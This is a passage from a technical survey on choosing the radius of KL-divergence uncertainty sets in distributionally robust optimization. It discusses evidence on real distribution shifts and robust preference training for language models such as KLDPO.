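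The sampling results don't transfer to the KL ball either, because of the problems already described with raw continuous samples and with estimating the mean of exp(L/μ). Li and colleagues (2024) left φ-divergences, which include KL, to later work, and the 2026 bounds still cover only Wasserstein distance.

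## Choosing the radius: coverage against conservatism

A radius can allow for sampling error or for a change in the distribution after sampling, and these purposes call for very different values. Sampling error arises because a finite sample never exactly matches the distribution that produced it. It shrinks as the sample grows, and statistical theory gives its size. The size of a later change in the distribution does not depend on the sample size.

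With 1,000 records, a standard radius for sampling error is about 0.0019. If the mean of a Gaussian variable later moves by half a standard deviation, the KL divergence D is 0.125, about 65 times that radius. With 100,000 records, the radius is a hundred times smaller, so the same shift gives a divergence about 6,500 times the radius.

### The empirical-likelihood radius

The figure of 0.0019 comes from the formula

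ρ = χ²/(2n),

where χ² is 3.84, the 95% quantile of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom (the distribution of a squared standard normal variable). The formula comes from empirical likelihood, a method that builds confidence intervals by reweighting the sample. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, analyses it for a ball that puts the sample in the first argument of the divergence. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, extend it to smooth φ-divergences, including KL(Q‖P0). They write the radius as χ²/n because their scaling makes the divergence twice as large.

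A KL ball around continuous data never contains the true distribution, so this radius can't work by coverage. It works because the learner only needs to bound one number, the true risk of a decision. Let m and s be the sample mean and standard deviation of the decision's loss. Putting the radius into the small-ball formula gives a worst-case risk of about

m + √(2ρ)·s = m + 1.96·s/√n,

which is the upper end of the ordinary 95% confidence interval for a mean. Reweighting the sample to move its average loss by e costs a divergence of about e²/(2s²). In 95% of large samples, the true risk is within 1.96·s/√n of the sample mean, so some reweighting inside the ball has exactly the true risk. The ball needs to contain that reweighting and not the truth itself.

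Lam tested this on a newsvendor problem with a fixed order and exponential demand, repeating the simulation 1,000 times. The intervals were meant to contain the true expected loss 95% of the time. With 30 observations and demand rounded to ten possible values, a ball large enough to cover the whole distribution gave an interval that contained the true loss every time, which is far more cautious than intended. The ball with one degree of freedom gave 94.4%. With continuous demand, neither ball could contain the true distribution, but the interval from the ball with one degree of freedom still contained the true expected loss 92.8% of the time with 30 observations and 94.5% with 50.

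The right quantile depends on what the learner wants to bound. The table gives 95% radii for 1,000 records:

| What the radius has to bound | Quantile | Radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lowest achievable risk, from above only | 2.71 | 0.0014 |
| The risk of one fixed decision, from both sides | 3.84 | 0.0019 |
| The risks of ten decisions with uncorrelated losses, all at once | 7.84 | 0.0039 |
| A whole distribution over ten outcomes | 16.9 | 0.0085 |
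| A whole distribution over 100 outcomes | 123 | 0.062 |

The top row comes from Duchi and colleagues, who prove that if the best decision is unique, the robust rule's worst-case risk exceeds the lowest achievable risk in 95% of large samples. Lam handles many decisions at once by taking the quantile of the largest squared error over all of them. That quantile grows with the variety of the available losses but doesn't depend directly on the number of possible outcomes.

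All these values assume independent records. If successive records are positively correlated, the sample contains less information than its size suggests. Duchi and colleagues show that coverage then depends on the ratio between the ordinary variance of the loss and its long-run variance, which includes the correlations over time. Suppose the correlation between losses one month apart is 0.5 and halves with each additional month. The long-run variance is then three times the ordinary variance, and the nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 74% of the time. Multiplying the radius by three restores 95% coverage.

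For a lender with 1,000 records and a 5% default rate, the standard radius would give a worst-case default rate of 6.4%, and the lender would still choose the unsecured loan. The move from a 5% to a 20% default rate has a divergence 73 times the radius.

### A radius from large deviations

Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, set a stricter standard for sampling error. They say that a learner is disappointed when a decision's true expected cost exceeds the cost predicted from the sample. If the prediction is the plain sample average, the probability of disappointment approaches one half, however many records there are. They look instead for predictions whose probability of disappointment falls at least as fast as exp(−rn), to leading order in the exponent, whatever distribution produced the data. The lowest such prediction is

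max over Q with KL(P̂‖Q) ≤ r of R(d; Q),

where P̂ is the sample.

The sample is now the first argument of the divergence, as in the set that Kuhn and colleagues call the likelihood ambiguity set. This order comes from Sanov's theorem, which implies that n draws from Q produce the frequencies P̂ with probability of roughly exp(−n·KL(P̂‖Q)). The set therefore contains the distributions under which the sample would not be too improbable, including some that give positive probability to outcomes missing from the sample. Giving such an outcome probability ε and scaling the others down proportionally gives a divergence of −log(1 − ε), so a radius of 0.05 allows ε to reach 4.9%. For the lender, the same radius allows a default rate of up to 14.9%, compared with 13.2% in the ball KL(Q‖P0) ≤ 0.05.

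The guarantee takes two steps. If KL(P̂‖P) is at most r, the true distribution P is in the set, and the prediction can't be too low. Disappointment therefore requires KL(P̂‖P) > r, and with K possible outcomes this has probability at most

(n + 1)^K · exp(−rn).

This holds at every sample size, even for a decision chosen after seeing the data, but it is a demanding standard. With 1,000 records, r must be about 0.017 for two outcomes and 0.072 for ten to bring the bound below 5%.

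Van Parys and colleagues prove that their prediction is the least conservative in this sense: if any other continuous function of the sample frequencies predicts a lower cost for even one decision and one sample, its probability of disappointment falls more slowly than exp(−rn) under some distribution. They prove a matching result for the predicted cost of the decision that the learner chooses. Both results concern predicted costs, so neither shows that the chosen decision has low excess risk.

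The radius r doesn't shrink as records accumulate. Even with unlimited data, the prediction stays above the true risk by about √(2r) standard deviations of the loss, or nearly a third of a standard deviation at r = 0.05. This margin makes the probability of disappointment fall exponentially toward zero as the sample grows. With the empirical-likelihood radius, the margin goes to zero but the probability of error stays at 5%. Neither result applies if the distribution changes after the sample is drawn, because both assume that the records come from P.

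### Three speeds of shrinking

In *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Blanchet and Shapiro classify radii by how fast they shrink as the sample grows. For smooth φ-divergences such as KL, the dividing line is 1/n. The worst case adds about √(2ρ) standard deviations to the average loss, and the sampling error of that average is about 1/√n standard deviations, so the comparison is easy to compute:

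| Radius | Robust margin ÷ sampling error, n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/n² | 0.045 | 0.0045 |
| 1/n | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1/√n | 8.0 | 25 |

The rows match the three cases in Lam's 2021 theorem. In large samples, the ball has no effect, adds a bias about as large as the sampling error, or adds a bias larger than that error. Blanchet and Shapiro show that these cases apply to the lowest worst-case risk, and also to the chosen decision if the problem is smooth and the best decision is unique.

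Blanchet and Shapiro point out that researchers often choose the radius so that the set contains the true distribution with high probability, and that such a radius usually shrinks too slowly. They recommend a slow rate only to a learner who thinks the deployment environment differs substantially from the data. The advice is sound but leaves the learner to judge how large the difference is. By Lam's theorem, even a radius of order 1/n doesn't improve decisions in smooth problems, so its benefit there is the upper bound on risk.

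### Mixing the nominal risk with the worst case

Some researchers keep the ball but give its worst case only part of the weight. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, minimise

(1 − θ)·R(d; P0) + θ·W(d),

where θ runs from 0 (the nominal rule) to 1 (the robust rule). This is the same as taking the worst case over all mixtures of P0 and a member of the ball, with weight θ on the member. Wang, Wang and Honorio (2023), in *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty*, study the same combination for sets based on a distance. Part of their aim is to free the learner from having to choose the radius carefully.

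For a small KL ball, however, changing θ is nearly the same as changing the radius. The mixed objective is approximately m + θ√(2ρv), which is the worst case over a ball of radius θ²ρ. Giving the worst case half the weight has the same effect as cutting the radius to a quarter. With ρ = 0.05, the lender switches to the secured loan when θ exceeds 0.61. This is equivalent to a radius of 0.019, close to the 0.021 at which the robust rule switches.

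Both papers show that, under certain conditions, the average loss and the worst-case loss can be weighted so that the optimal value of the problem is an unbiased estimate of the lowest achievable risk. The lowest average loss in a sample tends to underestimate that risk, because the learner has picked the decision that did best on that sample, and the worst-case value tends to overestimate it. But the right weight depends on the unknown true distribution, and an unbiased estimate of risk doesn't improve the decision itself. The weighting also corrects only for sampling error.

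Tsang and Shehadeh note that researchers don't agree on how to measure conservatism. Some use the size of the set, and others use the optimal value of the robust problem. A learner can compute both before deployment, but the performance given up depends on P.

### A small sample from deployment

To guard against a change in distribution, the learner needs information that the source data don't contain, most directly a few cases from the new environment. Xue and Sun train a robust model on the source data at each of several radii, test all of them on a small calibration set from deployment, and keep the best. In their experiment with a minority group, they used a calibration set with group labels to choose the strength of the penalty. They sought the lowest overall risk that kept the minority's risk no more than 25% above the majority's, and the chosen settings came reasonably close to that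 limit.

The main weakness is noise. Suppose that 20% of borrowers in the new market default and the lender tries out 25 loans there. There is a 10% chance that at most two of the borrowers default, which would make the unsecured loan wrongly look cheaper than the secured one. Estimating D is even harder. If five of the 25 borrowers default, the 95% confidence interval for the default rate is 7% to 41%, which corresponds to values of D from about 0.003 to 0.57.

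A radius chosen by performance isn't an estimate of D. In the trader's exposure problem, the best radius is exactly D after a harmful shift but zero after a benign one, however large D is. A selected radius of zero may therefore mean either no shift or a large benign one.

If a sample is good enough to set the radius, it may also be good enough to move the centre. In the exposure problem with a = k = 1, suppose the trader observes 25 losses after the shift and recomputes the best position from their average. The expected squared error of that average is 1/25, so the expected excess risk is 0.02, whatever the size or direction of the shift. Choosing the radius on the same 25 losses gives the same position if the average loss has risen, but if the average has fallen, no radius can increase the position. Tuning only the radius makes more sense for a model with thousands of parameters, which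 a learner can't refit on 25 cases. Zhou and colleagues use deployment data to correct the centre of a transport ball, so their valid radius can shrink as the new sample grows.

### A list of possible changes

Xue and Sun say that a learner without any deployment data can only hope to be robust to a prescribed set of possible truths. Their post-fitting calibration starts from a list of these truths. For a given radius, the learner trains the robust model, estimates the divergence of each listed truth from the nominal distribution, and checks whether the largest divergence is within the radius. The learner then selects the smallest radius that passes.

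In performative prediction, the check has to come after training because the radius affects D. In the credit experiment, the estimated divergence fell as the radius rose, so a bisection search could find where the two were equal. The resulting radii lowered the worst-case risk without making the model too conservative. If the model doesn't affect the data, no search is necessary, and the radius is the largest divergence on the list.

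The method fails if the true distribution is not on the list. It can also be too conservative when the list is right, because the radius reflects the size of the listed changes but not their direction. The lender in the earlier example has equal numbers of returning customers (2% default) and new ones (8%), and the only change it expects is that new customers may rise to 80% of applicants. The default rate would then be 6.8%, and the unsecured loan would remain the better choice. But this change in shares has a divergence of 0.193, and a KL ball of that radius allows a default rate of 23.2%, so the robust rule picks the secured loan. A lender with an explicit list would do better to take the worst case over the list.

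### Shifts between past periods or sites

A learner with records from several years or sites can set the radius from past changes in the distribution, for example by computing the KL divergence between each year and the next and taking a high quantile. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applies a similar idea to forecast errors instead of KL divergences. A model learns to predict a high quantile of the next error from current conditions, so the radius can be larger in volatile periods. At a quantile of 95%, the training loss penalizes a radius that is too small 19 times as heavily as one that is too large by the same amount. Other terms in the objective limit the size of the set and reward good decisions.

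Past shifts are usually few, which limits coverage. If the next shift is equally likely to take any rank by size among the past ones, a radius equal to the largest of N past shifts covers it with probability N/(N + 1). Ten past shifts therefore give about 91% coverage, and 95% requires nineteen. This assumption about ranks is also strong. If the lender's largest change in a decade was from 5% to 7% defaults, the radius would be 0.0038. A jump from 5% to 20% would have a divergence 37 times as large.

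KL divergence is also hard to estimate because it is infinite between two raw samples of continuous data. The learner therefore has to sort outcomes into categories or fit densities. Sorting misses any change within a category, and sampling error makes the estimated divergence positive even when nothing has changed. In that case, the average estimate for two samples of n cases each and K well-filled categories is about (K − 1)/n. With 500 cases a year and 20 categories, this is 0.038, which is enough to make the lender switch loans when there has been no change.

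The estimate doesn't have to be exact if the learner knows the shift will be harmful, because in the exposure problem the robust rule then beats the nominal rule for any radius up to 4D. There is no such margin for error if the shift may also be benign.

### Detection errors

Hansen and Sargent use detection-error probabilities to judge whether the available data could distinguish the worst-case model from the nominal one. They consider a statistical test between the two models and average the probability of rejecting the nominal model when it is true and the probability of accepting the nominal model when the worst-case model is true. If the average is close to one half, the data can hardly separate the models, and a cautious learner has reason to take the worst case seriously. If it is close to zero, the learner would already have detected the worst-case model from the data.

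For a Gaussian loss, the worst case over the ball raises the mean by √(2ρ) standard deviations. The best test with n observations puts its threshold halfway between the two means, so both error probabilities equal

Φ(−√(nρ/2)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Setting this to 10% gives ρ = 3.28/n, or 0.0033 with 1,000 observations.

This radius is of order 1/n, like the empirical-likelihood radius, because both are set by what the existing data can't rule out. It suits cases where the nominal model may have been slightly wrong all along, which is the main worry in macroeconomics, where the records are short. It gives no protection against a change that begins after the records end, because no test on the old data could detect one.

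The same calculation applies when the learner monitors the system after deployment. If the first review comes after m new cases, it will probably reveal shifts with a divergence well above 3.28/m, and the learner can respond. A shift of half a standard deviation has a divergence equal to 3.28/m when m is about 26. The ball then mainly needs to cover shifts too small for the review to detect, though a large shift can still do damage before the review.

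### The mean-variance frontier

Gotoh, Kim and Lim suggest choosing the radius by its price. The learner computes the robust decision at many settings, estimates the mean and variance of the reward at each by resampling the data, and plots one against the other. Because the variance falls faster than the mean at first, robustness is cheap at the start of the frontier. In the exposure problem with a = k = 1, it looks like this:

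| Radius | Position | Expected gain under P0 | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.495 | 0.81 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.480 | 0.64 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

Raising the radius to 0.005 reduces the expected gain by 1% and the variance by 19%. Raising it to 0.125 reduces the expected gain by 25%.

The method needs only the source data, and it is better than choosing the radius with the highest average reward on held-out source data. With enough records, choosing by average reward would always select a radius of zero here, because the nominal rule is the best one for the distribution that produced the data. The frontier shows how much average reward a larger radius gives up on the source distribution and how much it reduces sensitivity to small shifts. It doesn't show whether the shift being guarded against is likely, and where to stop along the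 curve remains a matter of taste.

### Starting from a tolerable loss

A learner can also turn the problem around and ask how large a shift a given model can survive. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn define the stability of a fixed model as the smallest shift that pushes its expected loss to a stated limit. If y is the limit, the smallest KL divergence is

I(y) = min over Q with E_Q[L] ≥ y of KL(Q‖P0) = max over t ≥ 0 of { ty − log E0[exp(tL)] }.

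Stability, I(y), is the radius at which the highest loss is y, so it is the inverse of the worst-case risk, which is the highest loss at a given radius. For the lender's unsecured loan and a limit of y = 0.15, I(y) is 0.070, the safe divergence calculated earlier.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler's s-value puts a similar quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. It is exp(−KL) for the smallest shift in distribution that would bring an estimated quantity, such as the average effect of a treatment, to zero. A value near 1 means that a slight shift is enough. If the effect is Gaussian across people with a mean of 0.3 standard deviations, the smallest divergence is 0.3²/2 = 0.045 and the s-value is 0.956.

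The same calculation, applied to the difference between two losses, can show when the nominal rule has no excess risk. Let a be the nominal rule's choice. Each alternative decision d has a smallest divergence at which it becomes as good as a. If the true D is below all of these divergences, a is still the best decision and has no excess risk. For the lender, the secured loan becomes as good as the nominal choice when the default rate reaches 10%, at a divergence of 0.021 and an s-value of 0.98, so the nominal choice is optimal under any smaller shift. This guarantee is useful only when there are a few distinct options, because with a continuous range of decisions, some alternative is usually as good as a after an arbitrarily small shift.

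Stability has the same weaknesses as the KL ball. If the loss has a heavy right tail, I(y) is zero for every limit y. If P0 is the raw sample, the model looks perfectly stable for any limit above the largest recorded loss. Even with a light tail, stability is hard to assess for a limit far above the nominal risk, because E0[exp(tL)] at large t depends on a few rare, high-loss cases. The measure is also pessimistic, because it assumes the distribution shifts in the most harmful direction.

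The learner can then ask someone who knows the business an easier question. A credit officer may have no view on whether 0.070 is a sensible radius, but can judge whether a default rate of 15% is plausible in the new market.

### Why source data cannot settle the radius

Suppose a learner uses a formula to compute, from the source records alone, a radius meant to cover any later shift. Compare two cases in which the records come from the same P0. In the first, the deployment distribution is also P0. In the second, the mean loss rises by half a standard deviation at deployment, so D is 0.125. The records have the same distribution in both cases, and so does any radius computed from them. A formula that covers the shift in 95% of samples in the second case must therefore also return a radius of at least 0.125 in 95% of samples in the first, where there is no shift.

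In the exposure problem with a = k = 1 and P0 known, that caution leads to an excess risk of at least 0.125 when nothing changes. The nominal rule has no excess risk in the stable world and 0.125 in the changing one. Which rule is better depends on how likely each world is, which cannot be learned from the records. In a third world with a larger shift, the formula's radius may be too small again. More source records would make P0 more accurate, but they would look the same in all three worlds.

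## Do real shifts resemble those a KL ball guards against?

The worst distribution in a KL ball gives more weight to cases with a high loss. A robust rule therefore helps most when the cases that become more common after deployment are those the nominal rule already handles badly. Finding out how often that happens requires real data, because it can't be derived from the bounds.

The density ratio w = dP/dP0 has mean 1 under P0, so if D is finite, the risk of any decision changes by the covariance between w and the loss:

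R(d; P) − R(d; P0) = Cov0(w, L).

Let L_a be the loss of the nominal rule's choice a and L_r the loss of the robust rule's choice r. Applying the formula to both shows that the robust rule has the lower excess risk exactly when

Cov0(w, L_a − L_r) > R(r; P0) − R(a; P0).

The right-hand side is the extra risk of r when there is no shift. A shift towards hard cases doesn't favour the robust rule if those cases are equally hard for both decisions.

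Two shifts of similar size can therefore have opposite results. In the earlier example with returning customers (2% default) and new ones (8%), raising the share of new customers from 50% to 80% gave a D of 0.193 and a default rate of 6.8%. If the shares stay at 50% but 38% of new customers default, D is 0.174 and the overall default rate is 20%. With a radius of 0.05, the robust rule picks the secured loan, and both shifts lie far outside the ball. The secured loan costs 0.032 more than the unsecured one after the change in shares, but 0.10 less after the rise in new customers' defaults.

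The worst shift with a divergence of 0.193 would have raised the default rate to 23.2%, so the change in shares did only 10% of the harm possible at its divergence. For the rise in new customers' defaults, the figure is 88%.

### Inputs, labels and cases never seen before

In a prediction problem, each case has inputs X, such as a borrower's characteristics, and a label Y, such as default. The divergence splits accordingly:

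D = KL(P_X‖P0_X) + E_P[KL(P_Y|X‖P0_Y|X)].

The first term measures change in the mix of inputs, often called covariate shift or X-shift. The second measures change in the relation between inputs and labels, or Y|X-shift, as when the same kind of customer starts to default more often. A KL ball of radius ρ can contain either kind of shift, or both, if the two terms sum to at most ρ. If the new distribution gives positive probability to a set of inputs that has zero probability under P0, the first term is infinite and no KL ball contains that distribution.

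With two labels and 0-1 loss, the worst distribution in the ball changes the relation between inputs and labels by multiplying the odds of a mistake by the same factor for every kind of input. For a classifier with a 10% error rate and ρ = 0.02, the factor is 1.78. The error rate rises from 30% to 43% for some inputs and from 1% to 1.8% for others. A real change might instead affect only a single occupation or region.

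If P0 is a raw sample with continuous inputs, each input appears once, with one label. The adversary can't change that label and can only give more weight to cases the model gets wrong. This imitates a change in the relation between inputs and labels if the sample already contains enough such cases.

### Group-robust training and the first benchmarks

Large neural networks can be accurate on average and still fail consistently on unusual groups, for example by relying on a correlation that doesn't hold in those groups. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tried to prevent this by minimising the highest training loss over a list of groups. The method worked only with stronger regularisation, because a network that fits every training case perfectly has zero loss in every group, so the worst-case loss can't be reduced further. A KL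 ball around the sample has the same problem, because if every training loss is zero, the worst-case risk is zero at every radius.

Two benchmarks from 2021 compared robust methods with ordinary training on many data sets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced the DomainBed test suite in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* and found that carefully implemented empirical risk minimisation did about as well as methods designed for new domains. Koh and colleagues, in *WILDS*, collected shifts from real applications and found that accuracy fell substantially even with the robust methods then available.

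Much of this work used images and text. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) points out that researchers had paid little attention to shifts in tabular data, although credit scoring and medical diagnosis rely on such data.

### How often the relation changes

The most direct evidence on the type of shift comes from *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023). They used US census records on income, public health insurance and moving house, along with data on traffic accidents and taxi rides. Most of the shifts were geographic, with a model trained in one place (the source) and tested in another (the target).

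To find out why accuracy fell, they used a method from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. It compares the source and target on a shared distribution of inputs, which has high density only where both of them do. The change in loss then has three parts:

- from the source's inputs to the shared inputs, with the source's labels
- from the source's labels to the target's labels, on the shared inputs
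- from the shared inputs to the target's inputs, with the target's labels.

The middle part comes from the changed relation between inputs and outcomes. The other two come from changes in the mix of inputs, and the last part includes the effect of inputs that are rare or absent in the source.

For example, suppose new customers rise from 50% to 80% of the lender's applicants, and the default rate among new customers rises from 8% to 20%. The shared distribution has 68% new customers. Moving to that mix raises the risk of the unsecured loan from 0.050 to 0.061. The higher default rate then raises it to 0.143, and moving to 80% new customers raises it to 0.164. The change in the default rate therefore accounts for 0.082 of the total rise of 0.114.

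Liu and colleagues examined 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. The changed relation was the main cause in at least 80% of them (one passage of the paper says 80% and another says 87.2%). They then chose seven settings for closer study:

| Shift | Fall in accuracy, points | Share due to changed relation | R² between source and target accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
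| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

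The shift in the last row is artificial and was created by resampling Californians by age to change the mix of inputs. The right-hand column shows how well a model's accuracy in the source predicts its accuracy in the target. The prediction is much better in the two settings where the mix of inputs matters most.

Liu and colleagues counted only pairs with a large fall in accuracy, so the 169 pairs are not a random sample of shifts. Their figures show what usually causes a harmful shift in these data, but not how often shifts are harmful.

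Missing variables are part of the explanation. The income data left out how well people speak English, which matters for earnings and differs greatly between California and Puerto Rico. When Liu and colleagues added that variable, the fall in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding it made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota.

The relation between inputs and labels can thus change because the mix of something unrecorded in the data changes. A KL ball around the joint distribution of inputs and labels can contain such a change, which is an advantage over sets that only reweight inputs, but the ball must also contain many other changes. The largest differences between California and Puerto Rico were among college-educated people in business and education jobs, whereas the ball's adversary raises the odds of a mistake for everyone.

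### Robust methods against ordinary ones

Liu and colleagues also tested 22 methods on these shifts, training more than 86,000 models. The ordinary methods included logistic regression, neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. The robust ones used chi-square balls, groups, or CVaR (conditional value at risk), the average loss over the worst share of cases. None used a KL ball, although a small chi-square ball behaves much like one.

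The robust methods were competitive in three of the seven settings (moving house, taxi rides and the artificial age shift) and did worse than other methods in the other four. Their results depended heavily on their setup. The tree ensembles did well in six settings, but they lost about as much accuracy between source and target as other methods did. Liu and colleagues suggest that trees may simply fit the source better. Since the robust methods all used neural networks, only the comparison with ordinary neural networks isolates the effect of the set.

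*On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts*, an enlarged version of the study, covers 60,000 configurations and finds that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and how its settings were chosen mattered more than the uncertainty set or its radius. The latest version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* by Wang, Liu, Cui and Namkoong, is the 2026 benchmark that Li and colleagues cite.

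Part of this result is unsurprising, because the tests measured accuracy and a KL ball can't change how classifiers rank by 0-1 loss. Any gain has to come from the ball's effect on the surrogate loss. The results are stronger evidence about robust training as people practise it than about problems such as inventory, where training and testing use the same loss.

Namkoong concludes in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a talk on the same project, that the worst case a robust method computes did not look like any real target. For a robust model trained on California, accuracy on the computed worst case was low even for California itself.

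In a further test, the team trained tree models on the worst-case distribution from a KL ball. In the health-insurance task, accuracy in the worst of 50 target states rose, but overall accuracy in the target states fell a lot. But on other tasks, robust methods didn't consistently help even in the worst state. The test is also an imperfect test of the KL ball, because the worst distribution changes with the decision, so a tree model trained on one fixed distribution doesn't follow the robust rule exactly.

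The same talk reports attempts to design a better set. For the shift from Nebraska to Louisiana, the team let the adversary change only selected variables and their relation to the label, starting with income, whose relation to the label had changed most. Performance varied a lot depending on which variables they selected. Namkoong still thinks robust methods are useful when a few variables describe the shift well, as when the shares of demographic groups change.

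A separate experiment covers shifts that change the values of cases. *Generalizable Machine Learning via Inductive Modeling of Distribution Shifts* (Liu, 2025) extends the stability measure of Namkoong, Ma and Glynn so that an adversary can change these values as well as reweight the cases. Each kind of change has its own penalty, and stability is the smallest total penalty needed to raise the loss to a stated limit.

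Liu compared neural networks that predict income. One network, trained with tilted training (another name for the penalty rule), was not stable when the adversary could change people's recorded characteristics. Another, trained against such changes, was not stable under reweighting. The perturbations were computed rather than observed, so the experiment shows what each method protects against but not which kind of change is common.

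### Robust training on human preferences

Language-model developers often fine-tune a model on records of which of two responses people preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this without building a separate model of people's preferences. For each pair, compute how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to a reference model. Subtract the same quantity for the other response and multiply by a constant β. The result is the margin M, and the DPO loss is

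log(1 + exp(−M)),

the logistic loss used for classifiers.

Preferences differ between regions and groups of users and change over time. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) therefore put a KL ball around the joint distribution of prompts, responses and preferences. They call this method KLDPO and also test a Wasserstein version.

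In practice, the user of KLDPO sets a temperature τ instead of a radius. The algorithm weights each pair in proportion to exp(L/τ), and these weights give the worst distribution for a multiplier of μ = τ. If each training step treats the weights as constants, the algorithm follows the gradient of τ log E0[exp(L/τ)], so KLDPO with a fixed temperature is the penalty rule.

The radius that corresponds to τ changes during training. At the start, the model equals the reference model, so every pair has a loss of log 2 and the same weight, and the implied radius is zero. Later it can become very large. At τ = 0.005, which Xu and colleagues used, a pair with a loss 0.05 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. Nearly all the weight can then fall on a few pairs, which brings the implied radius close to its maximum, log n.

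### What the preference experiments tested

The first experiment had the clearest shift. Xu and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-2, and an emotion classifier to generate artificial preferences. The training preferences gave 90% of the weight to fear and 10% to anger, and the tests moved the weight towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test was close to the training preferences but got much worse as the weight moved. Both robust versions stayed stable and did better than ordinary DPO under the shift.

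Xu and colleagues report neither D nor the radius, so their results don't show whether the shift was inside the ball. But D can be bounded for the version that averages the two emotion scores. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so the log odds of preferring one response to another lie between −1 and 1. If the prompts and candidate responses stay the same, D is at most 0.37, the value for a pair whose log odds change from −0.8 to 1. A ball of that radius around the true training distribution would have covered every shift in this version of the test. A ball around the recorded pairs would not have covered any shift in which a preference could be reversed, because each recorded pair has only one label.

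The second experiment used Llama models with 1 billion parameters, trained on preferences that combined two qualities, such as correctness and helpfulness. Their responses were scored on five measures, and both robust methods beat DPO on all five, whichever qualities were used in training. When those qualities were correctness and helpfulness, they were also two of the five measures, so protection against a shift can't be the whole explanation. All the models trained for four epochs (passes through the data). In the third experiment, ordinary DPO with a model of the same size did best after two, so DPO may have overfitted in the second experiment.

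The third experiment used public benchmarks. The table gives some of the scores in percent, with DPO stopped at its best epoch for the smallest model:

| Model size and τ | Following instructions, DPO / KLDPO | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion, 0.05 | 48 / 56 | 8 / 8 | 35 / 32 | 17 / 18 |
| 3 billion, 0.005 | 55 / 74 | 8 / 19 | 36 / 35 | 30 / 32 |
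| 8 billion, 0.01 | 62 / 75 | 3 / 22 | 44 / 36 | 33 / 37 |

The gains in following instructions are large, as are the gains in mathematics for the two larger models, but multistep reasoning got worse in all three. These tests don't measure the DPO loss under a new distribution of preferences, so the ball's guarantee doesn't cover them. The main comparison leaves out the models' scores before fine-tuning, so KLDPO may have improved the larger models' mathematics or only harmed it less than DPO did.

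The theory doesn't settle the question either. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of models, KLDPO's parameters approach the robust optimum at a rate of n^(−1/4), while ordinary DPO's parameters approach their own optimum at a rate of n^(−1/2). The theorem does not bound the risk under a shifted distribution.

### Reversed preferences and new prompts

Other work uses sets that fit preference data better. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) guards against changes in the prompts with a total variation ball, which can include new prompts if they are rare enough. *TPO* (2026) handles reversed preferences by treating each recorded label as certain and letting an adversary reverse it with probability at most ρ, which is now a Wasserstein radius.

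The effect is easy to derive. Reversing the label changes the loss from log(1 + exp(−M)) to log(1 + exp(M)), which is higher by exactly M. When M is positive, the adversary uses the full probability ρ, and when M is negative, reversing the label would only help the learner. The worst-case loss is therefore

log(1 + exp(−M)) + ρ · max(M, 0).

For ρ below one half, this loss is lowest at M = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or about 2.2 at ρ = 0.1, where the model is 90% confident in the label. Ordinary DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, while this one rises past that point. KLDPO, by contrast, gives more weight to a pair the model gets wrong, even if the label is a mistake.

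Liu and colleagues expect changed relations to be less common in language than in tabular data, because a text usually contains most of what is needed to predict its label. Texts seem less likely to contain enough to predict preferences, since two users can read the same responses and disagree about which is better. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, argue that shifts in language models also have an unobserved part. Established methods ignore it, and it can distort both training and evaluation. A ball around the joint distribution could in principle contain some of these changes, but Xu and colleagues tested such a ball only with artificial preferences.

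### Does tuning on the target flatter robust methods?

A robust method has a radius to set, and at a radius of zero it is the same as the nominal rule. If a researcher picks the radius that does best on target data, the robust method will therefore do at least as well as the nominal rule, apart from noise, even if a robust learner in practice would often pick the wrong radius.

In the trader's exposure problem, with D and the radius both at 0.02 and the two directions equally likely, the robust rule's average excess risk was 0.04, compared with 0.02 for the nominal rule. If a researcher instead picks the best radius after each shift, the robust rule's average falls to 0.01, so it appears to have half the nominal rule's excess risk instead of twice as much.

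Liu and colleagues measured the effect of tuning in the income task, with models trained in California and tested in Puerto Rico. Three ways of choosing settings from source data gave similar results, but choosing them with target data substantially improved the robust methods. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* notes that target data are often unavailable during model development, so these gains may not be achievable in practice.

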